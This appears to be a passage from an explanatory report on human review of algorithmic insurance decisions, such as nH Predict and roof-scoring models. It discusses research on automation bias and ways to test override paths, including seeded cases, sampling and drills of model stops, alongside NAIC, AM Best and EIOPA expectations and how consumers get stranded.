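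The memorandum does not give the number of cases referred to the doctors, so the staffing figures don't show whether they have enough time. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a doctor working eight hours would have half an hour per case, or ten minutes if each referred three.

No court has yet ruled on which account is true. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota described the use of nH Predict in coverage decisions as a question for later in the case.

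The same order could produce the most useful evidence yet on how insurers treat reviewers who disagree. UnitedHealth must hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. It must also hand over what its internal AI Review Board wrote about nH Predict, but not the source code. The magistrate judge cited a US Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the increase doesn't show how much the model contributed. Nor does it show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

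The magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer at a hearing on 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that the company wanted to add a filed-rate defence. Defendants generally use this defence to argue that a court should not award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The defence is unrelated to whether the reviewers did their job.

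### Underwriters who disagree with each other

Reviewers with time and good intentions can still judge the same case differently. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit at a large insurer in which underwriters independently priced the same realistic cases, written by the company's executives. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average price, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. Claims adjusters who estimated the cost of identical claims differed by a median of 43%.

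The audit did not involve a model, and a filed rate would prevent differences like these in most home and car insurance. But underwriters still use judgment to decide whom to accept and renew, so the outcome for the homeowner with the repaired roof could depend on whether a strict or lenient underwriter happens to review the case.

If an underwriter overrides a result that a colleague would have confirmed, at least one of them is wrong, so an override alone doesn't show that the reviewer corrected an error by the model. Showing that requires checking the override against the facts, such as a roofer's invoice or an inspection. Few published experiments have insurance staff review results that contain known errors, so most of the evidence on how well reviewers correct them comes from other fields.

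### Judges, child-welfare screeners and lenders

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers could not simply compare outcomes. Because cases go to judges more or less at random, they compared judges who release different shares of similar defendants.

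One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to draw on relevant information that it lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

Random overrides can do a lot of harm. Suppose an insurer's model produces 1,000 adverse results, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides a random tenth of them corrects 10 wrong results and overturns 90 right ones. A skilled reviewer might correct 60 wrong results and overturn 18 right ones. The first reviewer has made 100 overrides and the second 78, so a manager who saw only these totals might think the first reviewer was more careful.

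People can also do well when a model fails. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given the model wrong inputs for some families, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

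The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had independent grounds for doubt. The study measured whether workers followed the wrong scores, not whether each child got the right decision. Still, it is the closest parallel to an underwriter who has both a bad roof score and the roofer's receipt.

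The evidence from lending is mixed. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports that lending outcomes improved in a field experiment that gave some lenders limited discretion to adjust an AI model's credit recommendation with a slider. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines more than 240,000 loan applications at a European bank that paid its loan officers by volume. The officers could re-enter an applicant's data and get a new score, and they did so more often when the first score fell just short of the cut-off. An underwriter could do much the same by recording a newer roof than the house has, and a log of formal overrides would miss both practices.

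### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Once people have seen an answer, they tend to look for reasons it is right. Researchers call excessive deference to a machine *automation bias*. It affects experts as well as beginners, and a course on the limits of AI does not remove it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors correct wrong advice from a language model. They gave six written cases, each with advice from the model, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors got sound advice on every case, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap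 came from the three faulty cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial was small and used written cases rather than live patients. Many of the doctors still reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice. But they had more training in AI than most claims adjusters will get, and they expected to exercise their own judgment.

Reviewers may also defer to a result that is unfair rather than factually wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in about 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters with their own reputations at stake, so experienced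 underwriters may follow such recommendations less often.

The order in which reviewers see information can affect how well they correct a model's errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making 199 participants think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, such as having them commit to an answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked them less, though, which is a practical problem for an insurer that wants its staff to keep using them, especially when adjusters have a backlog and are tempted to open the model's estimate first.

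Workloads and targets can also make it sensible for employees to defer to a model. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, the coordinator could let one patient stay two days longer only by getting others out earlier. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool decides coverage. The documents on pay and discipline should help show how much pressure the staff were under.

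Employers have some reason to discourage overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. But a target that penalises every override penalises coordinators who have new medical evidence as well as managers who act on a hunch. A fairer target would count the overrides that turned out to be wrong and the wrong results that the reviewer let through.

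Long use of a model can also weaken the skills a reviewer needs to question it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. A similar loss of skill among underwriters would make it even harder to stop using a roof model and return to manual work.

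### Distrust after a visible error

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose between it and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

An underwriter who has just dealt with forty wrong results from the April photographs may start to override the roof model everywhere, including in counties where the photographs are recent. In the referral formula, *q* rises, but so does *r*. Homeowners who keep policies on failing roofs will not complain, so the insurer may take months to notice the mistaken overrides. Telling underwriters exactly which results the fault affected would help, because they cannot separate the bad results from the good with only a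 general warning that "the model has had problems".

### Can human oversight make a bad model look safe?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore do harm by making it acceptable to adopt a model that would otherwise look too unreliable, and by shifting the blame for its errors from the people who chose it to the employee who signed off the result.

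Suppose staff who decide claims by hand wrongly deny 4% of them. An insurer proposes a model that would wrongly deny 6%, but promises that human reviewers will catch 60% of those errors. Because of that promise, the regulator expects only 2.4% of claims to end in a wrong denial and approves the model. If the reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 5.4% of claims end in a wrong denial, and customers are worse off than before.

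PxDx resembles this in some ways. Each denial letter carried a doctor's signature, and a former Cigna official told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved the idea, although some executives thought it might be in "a legal gray zone". A customer who saw the signature could reasonably believe that a doctor had considered the claim. It is less clear that the signatures made the system possible, since state laws already required doctors to review medical denials, and without those laws Cigna might have sent the letters with no doctor involved.

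The usual reply to Green is that review works when reviewers have enough information, time and authority. The evidence is strongest for information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied what professional radiologists could see when they read chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved their assessments, but seeing an AI's predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew. The Allegheny workers and the best bail judges also seem to have succeeded because they had information that the model lacked.

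There is less evidence on how much time reviewers need. A second or two is too little to read a medical file, but that doesn't show that ten minutes is enough, or that twenty would be better. Van Terheyden's second reviewer had time to cite the records and still missed the point. The Allegheny workers overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval does not necessarily prevent reviewers from correcting errors. It may matter more at an insurer, where the supervisor's budget benefits from a denial.

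Reviewers' skill may matter as much as any of these. The bail judges all had ample legal authority, and most of them still made the decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them where the AI was better. Reviewers are therefore most useful to an insurer on cases where they have an advantage, such as those with a new receipt, a recent examination or a photograph of the wrong house. Asking them to re-score an ordinary roof from the same photograph the model used is more likely to do harm.

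Green is right that a rule requiring review is not evidence that review works, and the reply can become an excuse if an insurer explains every failure by saying that its reviewers needed slightly more time. But the findings do not justify giving up on reviewers, because someone has to be able to correct wrong results. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. That seems sensible for insurers too, so an insurer that tells a regulator its reviewers catch 60% of errors should have tested them.

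### Does discretion bring back bias?

Human reviewers may be more lenient with some people than with others, even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky after the state told judges to consult risk scores and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were more likely to override that default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

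In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' discretion reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that if the hotline had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. This shows that discretion does not always add to disparities, though it does not prove that the individual decisions were better. The best of the bail judges also did better than the algorithm on both fairness and accuracy.

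Models can also produce bias, so removing the human reviewer would not remove it from insurance. Cole and colleagues describe a lawsuit against State Farm in which Black homeowners allege that the company's algorithmic tools, rather than hostile employees, led it to handle their claims differently from those of white neighbours. If the plaintiffs are right, an adjuster who defers to the tools would pass the disparity on, much as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did.

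The risk of bias is greatest when a reviewer judges a person, for example by deciding whether a claimant sounds honest on the phone. It is smaller when the reviewer checks a fact, such as the date on a roofer's invoice, because the date is the same whoever sends it. But an underwriter may accept one homeowner's invoice and ask another homeowner for an inspection as well. An insurer has to compare how much proof its reviewers demand from different groups, as well as how often they decide in each group's favor.

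## Tests that an override path works

Green proposes that institutions prove human oversight works before they rely on it. An insurer would have to test the whole override path as well as its reviewers, because even an excellent underwriter can't help a homeowner whose email is never forwarded. The path works only if six things go right, and an insurer can measure each of them.

| Criterion | Measure | Example of failure |
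|---|---|---|
| Cases that need review reach it | Share of wrong adverse results that go to a reviewer | The insurer refers scores from 30 to 39, and the repaired roof scored 12 |
| The reviewer has the facts | Share of files that hold the consumer's evidence, the date of each input, the reason for the result and the deadline | The roofer's receipt is in the email system, and the underwriter sees only the April photograph |
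| The reviewer has authority and time | Share of cases the reviewer can decide alone, and minutes spent on each | The underwriter spots the mistake on day 38, but the colleague who must countersign is away until day 47 |
| The reviewer corrects wrong results | Share of the wrong results reviewed that the reviewer overrides (*q*) | A reviewer sees 25 wrong results and overrides one |
| The reviewer leaves right results alone | Share of the right results reviewed that the reviewer overrides (*r*), which should be low | After a bad batch of photographs, an underwriter renews every house, including those with failing roofs |
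| The change takes effect | Share of overrides that the policy, bill and letters reflect by the deadline and a month later | A weekly program sets the renewed policy back to "non-renew" |

An override path can miss some consumers at each step, and these losses add up. Suppose a model produces 500 wrong adverse results in a year. The insurer refers 60% of them to reviewers, the reviewers correct 70% of those, and 90% of the corrections take effect in time. The path then helps 189 of the 500 consumers, or 38%. The insurer could truthfully say that its reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, even though 311 consumers still have the wrong result.

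Measuring each step also helps an insurer decide where to spend money. In this example, raising the referral share from 60% to 80% would help another 63 people, while raising the reviewers' share from 70% to 80% would help another 27.

Average review times can hide very short reviews. If a doctor closes 90 files in one second each and spends 15 minutes on each of another ten, the average is about a minute and a half. Counting the files that a reviewer closed faster than anyone could have opened the attachments is more useful.

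### Two teams with the same override rate

An insurer is likely to give a regulator its override rate because overrides are easy to count, but the rate alone proves little. Suppose a model produces 10,000 adverse results, 500 of them wrong, and two teams each review all 10,000.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 400 | 400 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong results corrected | 350 | 20 |
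| Right results reversed | 50 | 380 |
| Share of the 500 errors caught | 70% | 4% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 87.5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 860 |

The share of errors caught is the number of wrong results a team corrected divided by all 500 wrong results. The share of justified overrides is the same number divided by the team's 400 overrides.

Team B did no better than chance. Since 5% of the results were wrong, overriding 400 at random would correct 20 on average. The team also did a lot of damage, because only 500 decisions would have been wrong without any review. If each mistake costs $8,000 and each review $60, as in the earlier referral example, Team A produces a net gain of $180 per case and Team B a net loss of $348.

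The override rate limits how many errors a team can have caught. If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 results, a team that overrides 0.1% of the results changes ten of them, so it has caught at most 2% of the errors. A rate close to zero is therefore a bad sign, unless the model is hardly ever wrong.

A high rate is harder to interpret, and a target rate can do harm. Suppose the insurer improves the model until only 100 of the 10,000 results are wrong. If Team A's skill stayed the same, it would now make about 120 overrides, and a manager with a 4% target would press the team to find 280 more. The share of justified overrides would also fall, from 87.5% to about 57%, because the team would have fewer wrong results to catch and slightly more right ones to override by mistake. Comparisons between years or teams should therefore rest mainly on *q* and *r*, which depend less on how good the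 model is.

In practice, nobody has a list of the 500 errors, so the insurer has to plant errors or find a sample of the real ones.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known correct answer, placed among real work. An insurer can make one by taking a closed case in which an inspection or an outside appeal settled the facts, changing the identifying details and attaching a wrong model result. The insurer then puts the case in a reviewer's ordinary queue. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

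Some of the seeded cases need correct model results, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. The insurer also has to tag the seeded cases so that no letter or payment goes out, and keep the tags hidden from reviewers.

Reviewers should know that the insurer uses seeded cases but not which ones they are. If too many cases in the queue contain errors, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how often they normally catch errors. With a real error rate of 5%, adding 60 seeded errors to a queue of 1,200 cases would roughly double the number of errors. Spreading them over several months would keep the error rate closer to normal.

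A perfect score on a small test is less reassuring than it sounds. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of wrong results, the chance of missing none in *n* seeded cases is *(1 − m)ⁿ*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For large *n*, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Seeded errors, none missed | Highest true miss rate at 95% confidence |
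|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An insurer whose reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors can conclude only that their true miss rate is probably below about 5%. If they miss three of the 60, the true rate could be as high as 12%. These figures apply to the reviewers as a group. If six reviewers handled ten cases each, one who caught all ten errors could still have a miss rate as high as 26%, so the insurer should not use the test to rank its staff.

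Sixty right results are far too few to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. A team that leaves all 60 alone could still have an *r* of nearly 5%. Across the 9,500 right results in the two-team example, that rate would produce over 460 wrong reversals, more than the 350 errors Team A corrected.

The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. Sixty copies of the repaired-roof case would test whether underwriters read receipts, but not whether they notice a photograph of the wrong building. The method's weakness is that insurers can seed only the kinds of error they have thought of.

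Seeded cases can also help an insurer look for bias. The insurer can send the same file to different reviewers under two names or two addresses, then compare their decisions and how much proof they ask for. Since the files are otherwise identical, the property's condition cannot explain a consistent difference.

Most of the path comes before and after the reviewer, so some seeded cases should start with the consumer's first contact. For example, a tester can email a roofer's receipt about a dummy policy without using the word "dispute". The insurer then records when the case reached an underwriter, what was in the file, what the underwriter decided and whether the policy was still active on day 46. A dozen such cases would almost certainly expose a path that fails half the time, but more often than not they would miss one that fails 5% of the time.

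### Hiding the model's result

An insurer can measure how strongly a model influences its reviewers by giving some of them the same files without the model's result. Suppose the model's result is adverse in 200 files. Reviewers who see the result uphold it in 194 of them, and reviewers who do not see it reach the same decision in 170. If the insurer assigned the reviewers at random, the difference of 24 files is roughly the effect of seeing the model's result.

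These 24 cases may not be errors. The model may have flagged real damage that a person would have overlooked, and someone has to inspect the roofs to find out. The insurance audit in *Noise* also found that human judgment varies a great deal without any model. The insurer should give some files to two reviewers who both work without the model's result. If they disagree in 15% of cases, a disagreement between one of them and the model does not mean much.

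Removing the score from the screen may not hide the model's result from blind reviewers. If they receive only houses with adverse results, they can work out what the result was. The insurer has to mix in houses that the model passed, which makes the test more expensive.

A cheaper version uses one reviewer for each file. The reviewer records a decision, sees the model's result and then records a final decision. Suppose 20 reviewers switch to the model's answer, and inspections show that the model was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. Seeing the result helped overall, but the insurer can use the six cases to find where its reviewers defer too readily.

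Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the score probably makes them look better in the test than they are in everyday work. Buçinca and colleagues found that committing first reduces reliance on wrong advice, so an insurer that normally shows the score first would be testing a more careful process than the one its customers get.

### Second review of a random sample

Seeded cases measure performance on errors the insurer has invented. To estimate performance on real errors, the insurer can ask a second reviewer to re-decide a random sample of finished cases. The second reviewer should work outside the team being tested, not know the first decision, and ideally have better evidence, such as a new inspection.

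The sample has to include results that the first reviewer upheld. An insurer that checks only overrides will learn whether they were justified, but not how many errors the reviewers missed. Overrides are much rarer than upheld results, so the insurer should sample the two groups separately and scale the findings from each sample up to its full group.

Suppose the insurer checks 100 of Team A's 400 overrides and finds that 88 were justified, which implies about 352 justified overrides in total. The insurer also checks 200 of the 9,600 results that Team A upheld and finds three errors, which implies about 144 missed errors in total. The estimated share of errors caught is 352 ÷ (352 + 144), or 71%, close to the true 70%.

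For Team B, the same samples would typically show five justified overrides and ten missed errors. The estimate would be 20 ÷ (20 + 480), or 4%.

The estimate for Team A is rough because it depends on only three errors found in a sample of 200 upheld results. The team could plausibly have missed anywhere from 30 to 415 errors, so the share it caught could be between 46% and 92%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, but not from a slightly better team. A larger sample of upheld results would narrow it further, while checking more overrides would hardly help.

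Sampling unreferred adverse results in the same way shows how many errors the referral rules missed. If the insurer finds an error in any of these samples, it should reopen the case. For example, if a review finds that a homeowner's roof is sound, letting the policy end anyway would be hard to defend.

### Later outcomes and the example of credit scoring

An insurer can check some overrides by waiting to see whether claims follow, as when an underwriter renews a house that the model would have dropped because of its roof. If 4% of sound roofs and 20% of failing ones produce a claim within a year, Team A's 400 renewed houses would produce about 24 claims, and Team B's about 77.

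One claim is weak evidence, because a bad storm can damage a new roof. A year without storms could also make Team B look competent. The insurer also gets no claims data on the houses it dropped, which are now insured elsewhere or uninsured.

Banks faced similar problems when they began to use credit scores, and they distinguish two kinds of override. In a *low-side override*, a loan officer approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off. In a *high-side override*, the officer refuses an applicant whose score is above it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, covered both kinds in its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models.

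A bank can check its low-side overrides against repayments. Suppose the score predicts that 15% of applicants just below the cut-off will default. Loan officers approve 300 of them, and 24 default instead of the predicted 45. If the score's predictions are otherwise accurate, the officers probably knew something useful, but if 45 had defaulted, their judgment would have added nothing.

High-side overrides are harder to check because the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it has to rely on recorded reasons and second reviews. They need particular attention because an officer can use them to turn people away for reasons unrelated to credit.

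In home insurance, renewing a policy despite a low roof score is a low-side override, and dropping a house with a passing score is a high-side override. An insurer that tracks only overrides of adverse results will miss the passing houses that its underwriters dropped.

The 1997 guidance is best used as the source of a method. It is almost 30 years old, and US bank regulators have since issued broader guidance on model risk. It is unconfirmed whether the 1997 text is still in force, and it never applied to insurers. In Britain, Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, notes that the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk require banks to have people who did not develop a model revalidate it. As of April 2026, these principles did not formally apply to insurers either.

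### Drills of a model stop

An insurer may never have stopped a model for real, so it has to practise. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows the duty manager's phone number, but staff have to switch the model off to find out that the underwriting system stores a missing score as zero. They do this first in a test copy of the system and then for one county in a quiet week.

The drill can begin with a false alarm about a batch of old photographs. Observers record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the model, how long that person takes to stop it, and how many adverse notices go out in the meantime. At the hypothetical insurer with 200 adverse results a day, 600 notices would go out if the stop took three days because the duty manager's password had expired. If 12% were wrong, 72 people would receive incorrect notices.

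The drill should also test whether staff can find the people already affected. The organisers can mark 50 dummy policies as scored from the faulty batch and ask staff to list every affected policy. If staff list only 41 of the 50, the insurer could expect to miss a similar share of real customers, perhaps because some records lack the photograph's date.

Underwriters should work without the model long enough for a backlog to form, because almost any team can cope for a morning. Staff should also practise restarting the model, since it may release all the held notices at once, including those an underwriter has already reversed.

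### What US regulators ask

In the introduction to version 5.0 of its draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the NAIC writes that insurers must show that oversight mechanisms are "in place and are functioning effectively". Most of the supplement's questions, however, call for a description of those mechanisms.

In the narrative part, regulators ask about the testing of AI systems, whether the testers are independent of the developers, and whether there is a human in the loop. Team A's employer and Team B's could both truthfully answer the last question with "Yes, an underwriter reviews every non-renewal."

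In the part on high-risk models, the insurer must describe how it tests a model's outputs and give the date of the last test. There is no equivalent field for testing the people who review those outputs, and no question about how often they override the model, how many errors they catch or how many correct results they reverse.

The checklist relies even more on documents. For topics such as staff training and consumer complaints, an insurer gives a document's name and a page number. NAIC staff added this so regulators could connect answers to documents, according to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. This makes false answers harder to give, but it also encourages insurers to answer by citing a written policy.

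Regulators want an insurer's risk assessment to cover *inherent risk*, meaning the risk before any controls. This partly addresses Green's concern, because an insurer cannot make a model look safer by promising that people will review its results. But the definition covers "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", and NAIC staff aligned it with a handbook on insurers' finances, so it probably refers to the insurer's losses. A wrong non-renewal can cost a homeowner thousands of dollars while barely affecting the insurer's accounts.

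Examiners can still use the draft to find the models that matter, and then pull files. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), some of the twelve pilot states used it in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Each state may change or add questions, so an examiner who wants the results of seeded cases can ask for them.

Regulators planned to take comments on version 5.0 in September and on version 6.0 in October, and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Adoption is unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026, and later versions may word the questions differently.

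### What AM Best looks for

In the August talk to regulators, Imsirovic of AM Best went further than the draft. Imsirovic thought policy alone was not enough because two companies with the same policy can govern their models very differently. A company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. It should also show what it did when monitoring found a problem. Imsirovic considered a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

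This standard is an improvement because an insurer cannot meet it with a manual. But one example shows only that an override is possible, and an insurer would naturally choose its best. Team B could produce 20 good examples from its 400 overrides. Imsirovic told Connecticut's commissioner that it was better to look for a pattern than for one document. A regulator could get closer to a pattern by choosing the cases at random, including some in which reviewers upheld the model's result.

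Many insurers cannot yet provide even one example. They most often tell Imsirovic that a human is in the loop, but they mostly say so in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation. The talk did not change AM Best's rating criteria, so no new rule lowers an insurer's rating for having untested reviewers.

### What EIOPA expects

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national insurance supervisors in the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to those supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, and creates no new requirements. The Opinion does not cover systems on the AI Act's high-risk list, so it matters most for home and motor insurance and for claims.

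EIOPA expects insurers to monitor the outcomes of AI systems regularly and, where appropriate, to audit them. It also expects "adequate redress mechanisms", such as a complaints procedure. The monitoring expectation could support most of the tests above, since a customer's outcome depends on the reviewer as well as the model. However, a supervisor could accept a monitoring schedule and a complaints form instead.

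The reviewers' accuracy is especially important for the roof model, because underwriters may have to make up for a score that no one can explain. EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain how some image-processing systems reach a result. Where there is no suitable alternative, it allows an insurer to compensate with other measures, such as human oversight. This is hard for underwriters to do without the roofer's receipt or an inspection, and an insurer that relies on their oversight ought to have tested whether they can do it.

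The Opinion also has a record-keeping template for higher-risk systems, which Burning Cost summarises in nine fields. These include staff roles, escalation procedures and fall-back plans, but the performance field is about the model, for which insurers are to define satisfactory performance in advance. It would be sensible to do the same for reviewers, because an insurer that sets the standard after the test can choose one its reviewers have already met.

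EIOPA wants controls to be proportionate to a system's likely effect on customers and on the insurer. Its criteria include how many customers the system affects, how autonomously it operates and whether the insurance is legally compulsory. By these criteria, a model that cancels motor policies should be tested much more heavily than one that sorts letters.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) supports this approach and calls for reasonable expectations about reproducibility and long-term data storage. A second reviewer cannot recheck a decision fairly without the photograph, score and documents the first reviewer saw. Despite the cost of storage, an insurer should therefore keep these at least until it has finished testing that year's decisions.

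### Where a policy would be enough

| Who asks | Question | Answer that could satisfy it | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC | Is there a human in the loop? | "An underwriter reviews every non-renewal" | Share of seeded errors corrected and of right results left alone |
| NAIC | How does the insurer find and resolve errors? | "Staff report errors to the model's owner" | Number of errors found, and share of affected policies restored in time |
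| NAIC | How does it track complaints about AI? | The page number of the complaints procedure | Share of justified complaints resolved before the deadline |
| AM Best | Can it show a case in which a person changed or stopped a result? | One case chosen by the insurer | Second review of a random sample |
| EIOPA | Does it monitor outcomes? | A monitoring schedule | The results, and what the insurer changed because of them |

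Regulators could close much of the gap by adding three questions to the supplement. They could ask for the date and outcome of the last test of reviewers, the number of wrong and right model results it included, and the share of overrides still in effect a month later. The questions would add less than a page, and insurers could not answer them from a policy document.

Insurers have a reason to avoid such tests, because the results could be used against them. If an insurer finds that its reviewers miss 40% of errors, customers who sue may obtain that finding, just as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are to receive what UnitedHealth's AI Review Board wrote. Regulators would keep answers to the supplement confidential as far as state law allows, but that probably would not stop a court from ordering the insurer to hand over its own copy. Regulators could make insurers more willing to test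 by being more lenient with those that find and fix their own faults and compensate the people affected.

The time required is a weaker objection, since sixty seeded cases at ten minutes each take reviewers ten hours. A small insurer with 200 adverse results a year would learn little from a sample, but a second person could check every case in about 67 hours, at 20 minutes each.

California has an early chance to ask for this kind of evidence. Its insurance department is surveying insurers on how they govern AI and will hold a public workshop on 15 December that covers human oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Survey responses are due on 30 December, and the department will use them to decide whether consumers need further safeguards.

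## How consumers become stranded

An insurer can use tests to find where its override path breaks, but the consumer sees only an unanswered email or a letter that explains very little. The best-documented cases come from health insurance, where patients seldom know whether a model produced the refusal. These cases are therefore evidence of what happens after an adverse result, but not of how often models cause one. Several come from the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, which combines a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults with focus groups of 45 people who had experienced a denial.

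### Before anyone reviews the case

Sometimes consumers are stranded because the insurer hasn't yet decided. Jaime, a focus group participant, lost consciousness in a restaurant, and an ambulance took him to a hospital outside his plan's network. He waited for hours while the hospital and the insurer phoned each other, until the insurer agreed to cover him there. He couldn't appeal during that time because the insurer hadn't refused coverage.

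Published response times are a poor guide to how often this happens. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers took a median of about one day to answer ordinary requests in 2025. But up to half of requests take longer than the median, and one patient's five-week wait barely affects it. Insurers also need not publish how many requests miss the legal deadline.

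Other consumers get a decision but no reason they can use. John's insurer paid for physical therapy after his first shoulder operation. It refused to pay after the second, a year later, telling him he had had enough appointments. That gave him no fact to dispute, so he planned to ask his therapist to "reword" the request and hope for the best. In Britain, the consumer group Which? found that a quarter of people whose insurance claims were rejected did not fully understand why.

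A consumer may also fail to reach anyone who can help. When Sally disputed a bill for an ultrasound, she occasionally reached someone, but staff transferred her back and forth, the phone "would ring and ring", and nobody returned her voicemails for two or three days. A documented case of an insurer's chatbot never connecting a customer to a person is hard to find, perhaps because people who give up on a chatbot don't complain. A small design mistake would be enough to block a customer. For example, a phone menu that requires a claim number before connecting the caller shuts out the homeowner with the repaired roof, who has a non-renewal notice but no claim.

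### After someone answers

Sally phoned before her appointment and someone told her that the ultrasound would be covered, but the insurer later refused to pay. Staff who can describe a policy but cannot commit the insurer may do more harm than an unanswered phone, because customers act on what the staff say. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, asked eight people whether their plan would pay for genetic testing and got "eight completely different answers".

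Consumers can also be stranded when responsibility is split between two companies. Some focus group participants did not know whether to take up a denial with their doctor or their insurer, and felt "caught in the middle". This is the nearest documented parallel to a dispute over a roof score, where the insurer may correctly say that the score belongs to the vendor, and the vendor may correctly say that only the insurer decides on renewals.

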